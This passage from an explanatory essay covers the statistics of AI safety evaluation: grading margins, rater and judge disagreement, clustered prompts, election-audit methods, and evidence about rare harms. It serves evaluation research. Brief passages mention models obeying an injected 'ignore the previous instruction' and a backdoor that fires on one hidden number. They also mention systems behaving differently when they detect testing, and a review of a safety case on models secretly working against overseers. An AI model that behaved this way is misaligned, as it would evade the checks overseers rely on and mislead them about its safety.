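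Raters still disagree when they are told exactly which rule to apply. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, ten people judged each sampled response against a stated rule, and their individual answers matched the benchmark's label 72.6% of the time. The responses were meant to be borderline, so agreement should be higher on an ordinary test, but a narrow pass or fail may well depend on responses like these.

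Experts can disagree even more. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from language models to invented messages about mental health. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable, their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated, and was lowest on suicide and self-harm. The differences were consistent, with one psychiatrist's average score as much as 1.69 points above another's on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different approaches to treatment. One prioritized safety, and another prioritized keeping the patient engaged. The panel was small, clinicians in this field often disagree, and five-point ratings leave more room for disagreement than a choice between safe and unsafe. Still, a company can't assume that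 experts will agree on its hardest items.

A pass or fail label can also hide what the raters disagree about. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses cases that depend on how language is used. For example, "ignore the previous instruction" may be a command from the user or part of a document the user wants summarised. A system that responds unexpectedly may have obeyed text it should have treated as data, misunderstood an ambiguous request, or refused too readily, and a "fail" label doesn't show which. Reynolds's benchmark therefore has separate grades for task success, policy compliance and visible risk, and allows an item to stay unresolved.

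In a pilot with 54 outputs, a model judge matched between 66.7% and 98.1% of Reynolds's labels, depending on the type of label. But most of the labels were the same, so a judge that always gave the most common one would have scored about as well. The judge never matched Reynolds's risk label on the few outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky.

### Answers that nobody will test

Some items have a right answer that is too costly or dangerous to find out. In Anthropic's virology trial, experts wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus, and graders scored them on paper. The only conclusive test of a protocol would be to build the virus. A second grader can check the first one's reading of the protocol, but if both wrongly believe that a step works, comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

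Mental health evaluations have a milder version of this problem. Jafari and colleagues point out that the effects of a response unfold over months or years, and that the same words may help one person and harm another. A psychiatrist who rates a single reply is predicting its effect, and evaluators can rarely find out whether the prediction was right.

### Harm spread over several requests

A user might ask ten questions, each about one ordinary laboratory step, and the answers together might explain how to make a toxin. A grader who sees one answer at a time could correctly mark each one safe.

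Some grading scales already take the whole conversation into account. *TRACE* (2026) has a separate level for conversations in which the cumulative pattern shows a harmful aim but the latest request can still be answered harmlessly. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) gives its second-worst score to a response that contains no harmful wording but conveys harmful content in the context of the whole conversation. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) gives each dialogue one score and tells the judge to consider the replies together.

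Missing context also makes annotators less consistent. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.63 on malicious image edits, compared with 0.85 on another part of the benchmark. The requester's intent is sometimes hard to tell from the edited picture alone.

### A second grader with the same blind spot

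A different judge or a better-worded policy may not catch a judge's mistakes. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) found that judges often give little weight to the policy they receive. The study tested 13 models with two altered definitions of safety. One made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made every mention of a restricted topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm support. On one set of prompts in four languages, the judges changed about 5% of their grades, although the new definitions required changing more than 15%.

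Most of the judges correctly applied an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they had not simply failed to follow instructions. When Alloula and colleagues replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" but kept the definitions the same, the judges changed more than twice as many grades. Removing the definition barely changed their accuracy under the standard policy. The judges seem to apply a boundary between safe and unsafe that they learned in training.

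With 500 responses, the shortfall of 10 percentage points means at least 50 grades that should have changed would stay the same, far more than either of the company's margins. A company that re-grades under a corrected policy may get nearly the same grades and wrongly conclude that the original ones were correct.

Changing the type of grader may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the language models it tested repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, another kind of automated grader. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated conventions in the human labels rather than a fault common to the judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that models share more of their errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer, so the most accurate second grader is not always the most useful.

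Agreement between judges cannot show whether their errors are correlated. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explains that when nobody knows the right answers, the same set of votes is logically consistent with both independent and correlated errors.

### Responses that change

Anyone can reread a saved response later, like a ballot. But sometimes the evaluator has saved only the grade, or the response makes sense only alongside a website or software environment that has since changed. The evaluator then has to run the prompt again, which produces a new item.

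*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran the same safety prompts many times and found that models with similar scores after a few runs could have substantially different failure rates. Suppose a system responds unsafely to a prompt one time in ten, and the grader missed an unsafe response on the first run. A new run would look safe nine times out of ten, even with a perfect grader. Repeated runs give a better estimate of how often the system fails, but they cannot show whether the original grade was right. Hardware can also affect results, as when GateAudit's winner changed with the type of GPU.

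### The cluster margin

A ruling that deflection is unsafe changes the grade of every response that deflects. The cluster margin is the smallest number of such rulings that must change to reverse the verdict.

For a pass under a count rule with an ordinary margin of M, an evaluator can compute it in two steps. For each shared decision, count the responses now marked safe that the opposite ruling would make unsafe, and sort these counts from largest to smallest as w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. If no response falls under two decisions, the cluster margin is the smallest k for which

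w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k ≥ M.

Suppose the company made its 500 prompts by filling in 50 templates ten times each, and one ruling settles all ten responses to a template. The 12 flagged responses can belong to at most 12 templates, so at least 38 templates have ten safe responses each. Reversing one ruling can add ten unsafe responses, and reversing two can add 20. The margin of 14 items under the plain rule is therefore a cluster margin of 2 rulings, and the margin of 5 items under the stricter rule is a cluster margin of 1.

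The table gives the cluster margins for other designs in which 2.4% of responses are flagged.

| Prompts | Templates | Cluster margin, plain rule | Cluster margin, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 (one prompt each) | 14 | 5 |
| 500 | 100 (five each) | 3 | 1 |
| 500 | 50 (ten each) | 2 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 50 (100 each) | 2 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 500 (ten each) | 14 | 11 |

With 5,000 prompts from the same 50 templates, the ordinary margin under the plain rule rises from 14 to 131, but the cluster margin stays at 2. The company needs more templates to make the verdict less dependent on a few rulings.

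Real grading disagreements also cluster. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines 33 responses that a person and a model judge categorized differently. The person called 22 of them "safe help", meaning the response limits inappropriate assistance and offers an alternative. The judge called 15 of those 22 "compliance". If compliance counted as unsafe, a single decision about where safe help ends could change 15 grades, enough to reverse a fail with an ordinary margin of 15.

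Every grade in a test depends on the same policy wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, as three annotators confirmed for each version, and had judges grade the same records of AI agents at work under each version. Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of one judge's grades, beyond the changes seen when simply rerunning the judge. On 500 responses that would be about 45 grades, though some changes might cancel out. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest judge in the study, showed no such excess.

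Weng and colleagues also switched from a strict policy to a lenient one, which should change grades. The switch changed 32% to 71% of them, nearly always from unsafe to safe. These judges responded much more strongly than those Alloula and colleagues tested, probably because the new policy changed only how much risk to tolerate and the records included many ambiguous cases. Alloula and colleagues had asked judges to apply safe and unsafe labels that contradicted their training. In either case, if two defensible policies give different verdicts, the cluster margin is 1, however many items the test has.

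A cluster margin of 1 does not make a verdict likely to be wrong, since all 50 of the company's rulings may be obvious. But a reviewer with limited time would do better to read those rulings than 50 random responses.

### What a clean sample shows

An item-by-item audit can still work when items share templates, however the errors are distributed, as long as the second grader judges every response correctly. The audit fails when the second grader also makes one ruling per template and may make the same mistake as the first.

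Suppose the first grader misjudged one template, so ten responses marked safe are unsafe and the pass under the stricter rule is wrong. The company's sample of 220 will include about 4.5 of the ten on average. If the second grader has a 30% chance of making the same wrong ruling, the audit will confirm the wrong pass about 30% of the time, despite a nominal risk limit of 5%. Re-grading all 488 responses would not help. The company would report 220 separate confirmations based on at most 50 separate rulings.

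A statistical bound can overstate the evidence in the same way. The company's stricter rule treats the 500 prompts as independent. If the ten responses to each template were always all safe or all unsafe, the test would contain only 50 independent observations, and even with no failures the exact 95% upper bound would be 5.8%. No result could then pass the stricter rule. Most templates would be less uniform than that, but the adjustment can still be large. Reynolds's 54 outputs came from 18 items, each run on three models. When the uncertainty was calculated from 18 groups instead of 54 separate outputs, the data for four of the six label types were no longer sufficient to distinguish the judge from one that always gives the same answer.

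### Recording more than one admissible grade

Election auditors have a method for ambiguous ballots. In an ordinary comparison audit, the voting system must record one reading of each mark, so an auditor who reads an unclear mark differently has found a discrepancy, even though neither reading is clearly wrong. Fuller and colleagues let the record list every admissible reading instead. Their "conservative" version counts each ambiguous ballot in the way that is worst for the reported winner, and an auditor's reading is not evidence against the record if the record lists that reading.

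In a simulated election with 100,000 ballots, 0.5% of them ambiguous, and a lead of 1% of the vote, officials had to draw 1,028 ballots with ordinary records to finish 95% of audits in one round. They had to draw 938 with conservative records and 920 with records that give each reading a probability, though audits using the latter can do worse than ordinary ones if the probabilities are wrong.

Safety raters can provide the same kind of record. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. In their simulations, forced choices understated how common a property such as toxicity was. With a "maybe" option for cases where both "yes" and "no" are reasonable, one rating per item did about as well as three without it.

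With this information, the company can report its margin as a range. Suppose reviewers decide that 4 of the 12 flagged responses could reasonably be called safe, and that 9 of the 488 safe ones could reasonably be called unsafe. The number of unsafe responses is then between 8 and 21. Under the plain rule, the system passes on every reading, with a lower margin of 5 and an upper margin of 18. Under the stricter rule, the result ranges from a pass with a margin of 9 to a fail with a margin of 5. Fuller and colleagues call an election indeterminate if no candidate wins on every admissible reading, and the result under the stricter rule is indeterminate in the same sense.

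An audit should use the lower margin. The company counts all nine contested "safe" responses as unsafe, which gives 21, so the pass under the plain rule is wrong only if at least 5 of the other 479 responses graded safe are actually unsafe. Confirming the pass at a 5% risk limit takes 215 re-grades, compared with 93 for the original margin of 14, but contested items can no longer trigger a full re-grade. Under the original margin, if a second grader had an even chance of calling each of the nine unsafe, the sample of 93 would contain at least one apparent error about 60% of the time, forcing a full re-grade even though the verdict was sound.

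Fuller and colleagues' method reduced the work in their case, but here it more than doubles it, because the company has many more contested items relative to its margin. The share of contested items in a safety test can be high. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASSEBench, a set of 2,293 records of AI agents at work. In the 1,476 records that concern safety, experts flagged borderline cases and labelled them under both a strict and a lenient standard, so anyone can compute a verdict and a margin under each. Weng and colleagues put the ambiguous share at about 10%. If 10% of the company's 500 responses were contested, most of them among those marked safe, the worst-case count would be far above 25 and the verdict would be indeterminate under both rules.

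The choice of standard also affects how accurate a grader appears. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking matched 68% of ASSEBench's strict labels and 83% of its lenient ones. An evaluator who reports a grader's error rate needs to state which standard the rate is based on.

A developer might be tempted to call every inconvenient grade contested, or none of them. It is safer if reviewers mark contested items before they know the total and the developer publishes how many they marked.

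### Sampling whole groups

If graders can see a problem only by reading several responses together, an auditor can draw whole groups instead of single responses. With 50 templates of ten responses each, 14 or more wrong grades must involve at least two templates. If two templates contain errors, a random sample of 39 templates has at least a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Under the stricter rule, where a single template could hold all the errors, the auditor needs to draw 48 for the same chance.

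Checking whole groups takes much more reading. Checking 39 templates in full means reading 390 responses, and checking 48 means reading 480, compared with 93 and 220 for single responses. The extra reading is worthwhile only if an expert who reads a group together notices errors that an expert reading single responses would miss. If one ruling does settle a template, the company might as well make all 50 rulings again.

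When harm builds up over a conversation, an evaluation should count each conversation as one item from the start, which leaves fewer items. If the company's 500 requests made up 100 conversations of five each, the stricter rule would allow only one unsafe conversation, and a result with no unsafe conversations would have a margin of 2.

### Separate panels

If the company is concerned that a second grader will repeat the first one's mistakes, it can bring in people who had no part in the original grading. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts each saw the instruction, the interaction history, the screenshot, the safety rules and the agent's output. They did not see the model's name, the automated score or each other's grades. They flagged uncertain cases for a third expert, but the study measured agreement on the grades they gave before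 that expert stepped in.

That order matters because a panel's final grades look unanimous even if its members disagreed on a third of the items. Two panels that work separately provide more information. If one finds 12 unsafe responses and the other finds 19, both results pass under the plain rule, but only one passes under the stricter rule. Averaging the two counts would hide that disagreement, which is why Jafari and colleagues recommend keeping experts' separate judgements.

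Panels are expensive, since having three psychiatrists rate 360 responses took 1,080 sets of ratings. Elections have a similar problem. In Fuller and colleagues' Louisiana example, ruling on every ambiguous ballot among 2 million would mean examining about 10,000 ballots, whereas a comparison audit of a race with a 1% lead needs about 1,000 in total. A company can save money by sending a panel only the contested items, one example of each shared ruling, and a random sample of the rest in case the reviewers overlooked something.

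Resolving a dispute between a developer and a critic can take less work. In what Fuller and colleagues call a competitive audit, each candidate submits a complete record of the ballots, listing every reading the candidate considers admissible for each one. If two records disagree about whether a candidate won, they must have no reading in common on at least one ballot. An official examines that ballot and counts it against whichever record is wrong. Examining a small, fixed number of ballots is enough, whatever the margin, even with some allowance for honest mistakes. A developer and a critic could likewise each submit a full list of grades, and a referee could read a few of the responses on which the lists conflict. This would expose careless or dishonest grading, but it would not settle a disagreement about what the policy means, since the referee would have no better answer than they do.

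### Where the guarantee cannot be restored

The company can handle some of these problems without giving up the 5% risk limit, but each remedy has a drawback. If a response is lost, the company can count it as unsafe and accept a smaller margin. If a few items are contested, it can use the lower margin. If harm builds up within recorded conversations, it can grade and sample whole conversations.

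Even a full re-grade by perfect readers would not settle an indeterminate verdict, because the verdict depends on which reading of the policy applies. Someone has to choose that reading, and anyone who does so after the results are in is also choosing the verdict. Fuller and colleagues prove their results only for candidates who win or lose on every admissible reading.

If there is a 30% chance that the second grader would repeat the mistakes that produced a wrong pass, the chance of confirming that pass is at least 30%, however large the sample, and could be as high as 33.5% (the 30%, plus 5% of the remaining 70%). A separate panel may lower the 30%, but the company cannot measure that chance without reference grades that it trusts more than the panel's.

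When nobody can test whether a response is dangerous, an audit can confirm only a narrower claim, for example that a named panel would judge at most 25 of the 500 responses dangerous. The 5% limit then applies to the panel's judgments, and the company has to argue separately that those judgments are correct. An audit also cannot protect against a user who spreads a harmful project over several accounts, because the log does not show which requests belong together, so the auditor cannot sample them as a group.

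## What a large margin does not show

Suppose a panel re-grades all 500 of the company's responses and agrees with every grade. The pass under the plain rule then has a margin of 14 and no grading errors, but the company still does not know how the system would respond to a 501st prompt.

An election has no such gap, because officials count every ballot cast and those ballots decide the winner. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to testing language models that sort research papers for literature reviews, makes the same point about a review in which the tester knows the right label for every abstract. The tester then has the whole population, and "the concept of sampling error is meaningless". The company's 500 prompts, however, are only a sample of what users might type.

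Under a plain count rule, the margin applies only to the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on that fixed set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is less certain because the benchmark's designers could have chosen other questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

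### Equal margins, different evidence

These three tests all pass the 5% limit with a margin of 14.

| Prompts | Unsafe responses | Exact 95% upper bound | Verdict under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 1 | 1.7% | Favourable, margin 7 |
| 500 | 12 | 3.9% | Favourable, margin 5 |
| 5,000 | 237 | 5.3% | Unfavourable, margin 13 |

The recorded rate in the largest test is 4.74%. Even if that is the true rate and the grader makes no mistakes, a new sample of 5,000 prompts would fail the plain rule about 18% of the time. If the recorded rate in the smallest test is the true rate, a new sample would almost never fail.

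The stricter rule separates the three because it allows for sampling error. But its bound applies to a wider population only if the prompts represent that population. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) places the same condition on its own intervals.

### Sampling error and grading error

A company that ignores the error from its choice of judge can become overconfident as it adds prompts. Suppose that switching between equally reasonable judges typically moves the recorded unsafe rate by one percentage point. With 500 prompts and 2.4% flagged, the standard error from sampling is 0.68 points, and combining it with the judge error gives 1.21 points. With 5,000 prompts and the same rate, the sampling error falls to 0.22 points, but the combined error falls only to 1.02. The company would think its uncertainty had fallen by two-thirds, when it had actually fallen by about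 a sixth.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured these sources on 141 responses to AILuminate prompts. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average grade, and judges' disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. In this safety test and a test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Three judges are too few to show how much judges in general differ, but the result held when Messing left out any one of them.

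On MMLU, by contrast, an answer key replaces the judge, and differences between questions accounted for most of the variance. A tester with an answer key should therefore spend extra money on more questions, while a safety tester may do better to add judges. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error at nine times the cost.

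### Prompts that differ from real use

A large sample can still miss the uses that matter. Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to measure this.

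Suppose a system gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains one particular eight-digit number. If the company runs 5,000 prompts, each with a random eight-digit number, it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of including the right one. The company will almost certainly record no unsafe responses and a margin of 251, even though an attacker who knows the number will succeed every time.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a general version of this in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. A model claimed to be right on every task in a large structured family can have all its errors in a small untested part, and no feasible number of queries can rule that out without some knowledge of the model's structure. Claims about average performance are easier to certify, but testing a model in ten unrelated settings can still take about ten times as many queries as testing it in one. A shared set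 of prompts can reduce this number if the settings overlap.

Inferring how a product will perform from a benchmark result requires separate evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the example of legal research tools that vendors claimed were free of hallucinations because of how they were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. A system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

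### Rare harms

A system with a true harm rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of producing no harmful output on n independent prompts. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability and calculates how many prompts a system must complete without harmful output to keep it below 5%. The last column applies the same formula to a test of 500 prompts.

| True harm rate | Clean prompts needed | Chance of a clean result on 500 prompts |
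|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% |

A clean result on 500 prompts has a margin of 26 under the plain rule, whichever row the system belongs to. That result is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Rare harms still matter when a system has many users. Broadwater estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a million requests would produce about 100 harmful responses. A company might tolerate 100 rude replies, but not 100 usable weapon recipes.

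Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. Suppose the harm rate is either p or half of p. If p is 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds of the higher rate by about 14. If p is 1 in 1,000, it lowers those odds by only 23%. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds if p is below about 1 in 70,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The argument doesn't establish that any particular biological or nuclear risk is that rare.

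Kaur says that, at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output. This is easy to misread, because both results favour the lower of the two rates being compared. The clean result only favours it more strongly. The rates predict about five and three harmful outputs, so even one is fewer than either predicts.

Skilled testers can get more evidence from fewer attempts. Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. But to measure the 90% success rate, testers must try the campaign on a model they know has the dangerous ability, and laboratories almost never report that rate.

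Statisticians can also estimate how likely rare events are without waiting for them to occur by chance. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works in stages. It keeps the prompts that produce the most severe responses, generates variations on them, and repeats the process at a higher level of severity. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three stages, the final behaviour has an estimated probability of 1 in 1,000. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

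However, it needs a graded measure of severity, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to overlong and repetitive output rather than dangerous content. They warn against reading their results as rates in real use because their prompts come from an artificial distribution. For a given query, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model, where harmful outputs are common, and uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of such outputs in the original model.

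### Evidence that a capability is absent

Developers often conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability because its attempts failed. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat this inference as a hypothesis test whose threshold is a success rate that would be dangerous. They report that several widely cited findings of absence came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims.

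Google's model succeeded at 0 of 13 simulated attacks. If these challenges were a random sample of similar ones, the exact 95% upper bound on the model's success rate would still be about 21%. To rule out a 5% success rate with the same confidence, a developer would need to see the model fail 59 challenges in a row.

A developer who makes several such claims at once needs more failures for each one. The simplest way to keep the total risk of a false claim at 5% across four abilities is to allow each test a risk of 1.25%, which raises the required failures per test from 59 to 86. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a sequential test that can stop early and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

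More trials don't help if the tasks measure the wrong thing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the argument that a model cannot secretly work against its overseers. The reviewers found that the tests of stealth and situational awareness gave moderate support to narrow claims. They mainly disputed whether the tests captured the relevant abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

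### Differences too small to verify

When a company says that its new system is safer than the old one, the improvement may be too small for the test to detect. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies this mainly for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the model's error rate is ε, the tester has m answers with known correct labels, and L limits how sharply the calibration gap can change as confidence changes. Then the smallest error that any method can guarantee in estimating the average gap is of the order

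(Lε/m)^(1/3),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This is a worst-case result. It assumes that the gap changes smoothly, that the model's confidence scores cluster near its accuracy, and that the tester takes questions as they come. Testers who choose which confidence levels to examine can do better, with an error of the order √(ε/m).

Wang also finds that a tester with far fewer than 1/ε labelled answers, where ε is the model's error rate, cannot detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate itself. For a model that errs once in 1,000 answers, the tester needs on the order of 1,000 labelled answers, and a more accurate model would require more.

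These limits are much less severe for pass rates. Wang lists typical claimed improvements as too small to verify on seven of 11 benchmarks, but bases this on the calibration formula. For SWE-bench Verified, that formula puts the smallest verifiable improvement at 11 percentage points, while typical improvements are 5 to 15. The ordinary formula for accuracy, 2√(ε(1 − ε)/n), gives about 4 points, which is smaller than any of those improvements. Using the accuracy formula, Wang finds that 15 of 64 comparisons between models were too close to call or borderline. They involved older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

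A comparison can have a large margin and still not show which system performs better. Suppose two systems give 120 and 140 unsafe responses to 5,000 prompts. The first leads by 20 grades, but the floor from the accuracy formula is about 22, and that allows for sampling error in only one system. If the company tested the systems on separate sets of prompts, the floor would be about 31. Using the same prompts for both could lower it.

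Wang also proves a limit on evaluation without known correct answers. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one can produce identical outputs, so in the worst case no method that uses only the outputs can tell them apart. Model judges can still be useful, since they may produce many of the right answers, but the theorem is a reason to check them against outside labels.

### The choices behind the count

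The margin changes with the threshold, as applying the six rules to the same 500 grades showed. It also changes with less visible decisions made before counting.

The choice of judge can matter as much. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 for deception in 120 simulated conversations. Opus 4.7 graded 80% of the transcripts as complying with the policy, while Grok 4.3 graded 95% of the same transcripts as complying. If the rule required 85%, GPT-5.5 would pass with a margin of 13 under Grok's grades and fail with a margin of 6 under Opus's.

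Other settings also changed the result. When GPT-5.5 judged the conversations, the rate was 82% with Grok playing the user and above 90% with GPT-5.5 in that role. Regenerating the conversations under the original settings gave rates from 82% to 87%. The choice of judge also affected the ranking of three systems, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked itself first. Fogliato and colleagues advise against basing a release decision on a gap smaller than the shift from reasonable changes in settings.

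Even an audit of a benchmark can go wrong in ways that its published numbers hide. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe faults in their own work. They had edited items from five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores changed only when they should. Among the faults were these:

- One model scored 0.99 on a test of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score meant that the model nearly always preferred the stereotype.
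- A program that extracted answers from text could read only 44% of one model's answers on a test of truthfulness, and marked the rest wrong.
- Some edits never reached the scoring program, so the scores could not have changed.
- While fixing that fault, Li and colleagues introduced another. The new program looked for two words among the model's 50 likeliest next tokens, usually found neither, and fell back on the more common label. The scores then seemed perfectly stable under some kinds of edit.

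A score of 0.99 on 200 items means 198 correct answers. If the pass mark were 90%, the margin would be 19 items, but the cluster margin would be 1, because a single setting determined which sentence counted as correct.

None of the ten combinations of model and benchmark could have met the full standard that Li and colleagues set for a confirmed result, because two of the six required checks were not yet fully in place. This is one case study with two small models, so it shows that such faults happen but not how often. Li and colleagues ask auditors to publish a log of every fault, including how they found it, what the wrong number looked like and how much the correction changed it.

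The problem extends beyond audits. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) catalogued 57 ways benchmarks can mislead their users. They judged that all 26 benchmarks they examined had a significant risk in at least one of five areas, such as coverage or consistency.

### Sound verdicts with a margin of one

A narrow verdict can still be right. Suppose the grader flags 224 of 5,000 responses, the most that the stricter rule allows, so the margin is 1. If experts then read all 5,000 responses independently and agree with every grade, the company has good grounds for the pass, provided the prompts were a fair sample.

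A pass with 120 flagged responses has a margin of 105, but it is wrong if the grader misses 60% of failures and raises no false alarms.

If a grader's only errors are false alarms, correcting them cannot reverse a pass, even one with a margin of 1. A small margin is a reason to check the grades, but the check may well confirm them, as most recounts of close elections do.

### What to report beside the margin

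Evaluators often leave out the figures that readers need to interpret a result. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

It also needs to be clear what is being counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported problems on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that readers can work out the share of prompts with a problem but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience.

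The interval should be wider when prompts are related. If each template supplies m prompts whose results have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the company's 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 3.9% to roughly 4.5%.

The company could publish these figures with its verdict. The last three entries are invented for illustration.

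| Figure | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision rule, and when the company set it | At most 5% unsafe, set before the test |
| Unsafe responses, prompts, responses per prompt | 12, 500, 1 |
| Margin and cluster margin | 14 grades, or 2 rulings if the prompts come from 50 templates |
| 95% upper bound, without and with an allowance for related prompts | 3.9% and roughly 4.5% |
| Lowest harm rate that a clean result would have ruled out | 0.6% |
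| Grader's error rates, and the labels behind them | Misses 10% (50 unsafe responses), wrongly flags 0.5% (200 safe ones) |
| Unsafe counts under other reasonable judges | 9 to 19 |
| Source of the prompts | Written by staff to imitate misuse, not drawn from real traffic |

If there is room for only two figures beside the margin, the most useful are the upper bound, which allows for prompts the company did not run, and the missed-failure rate, which allows for failures its grader did not catch.
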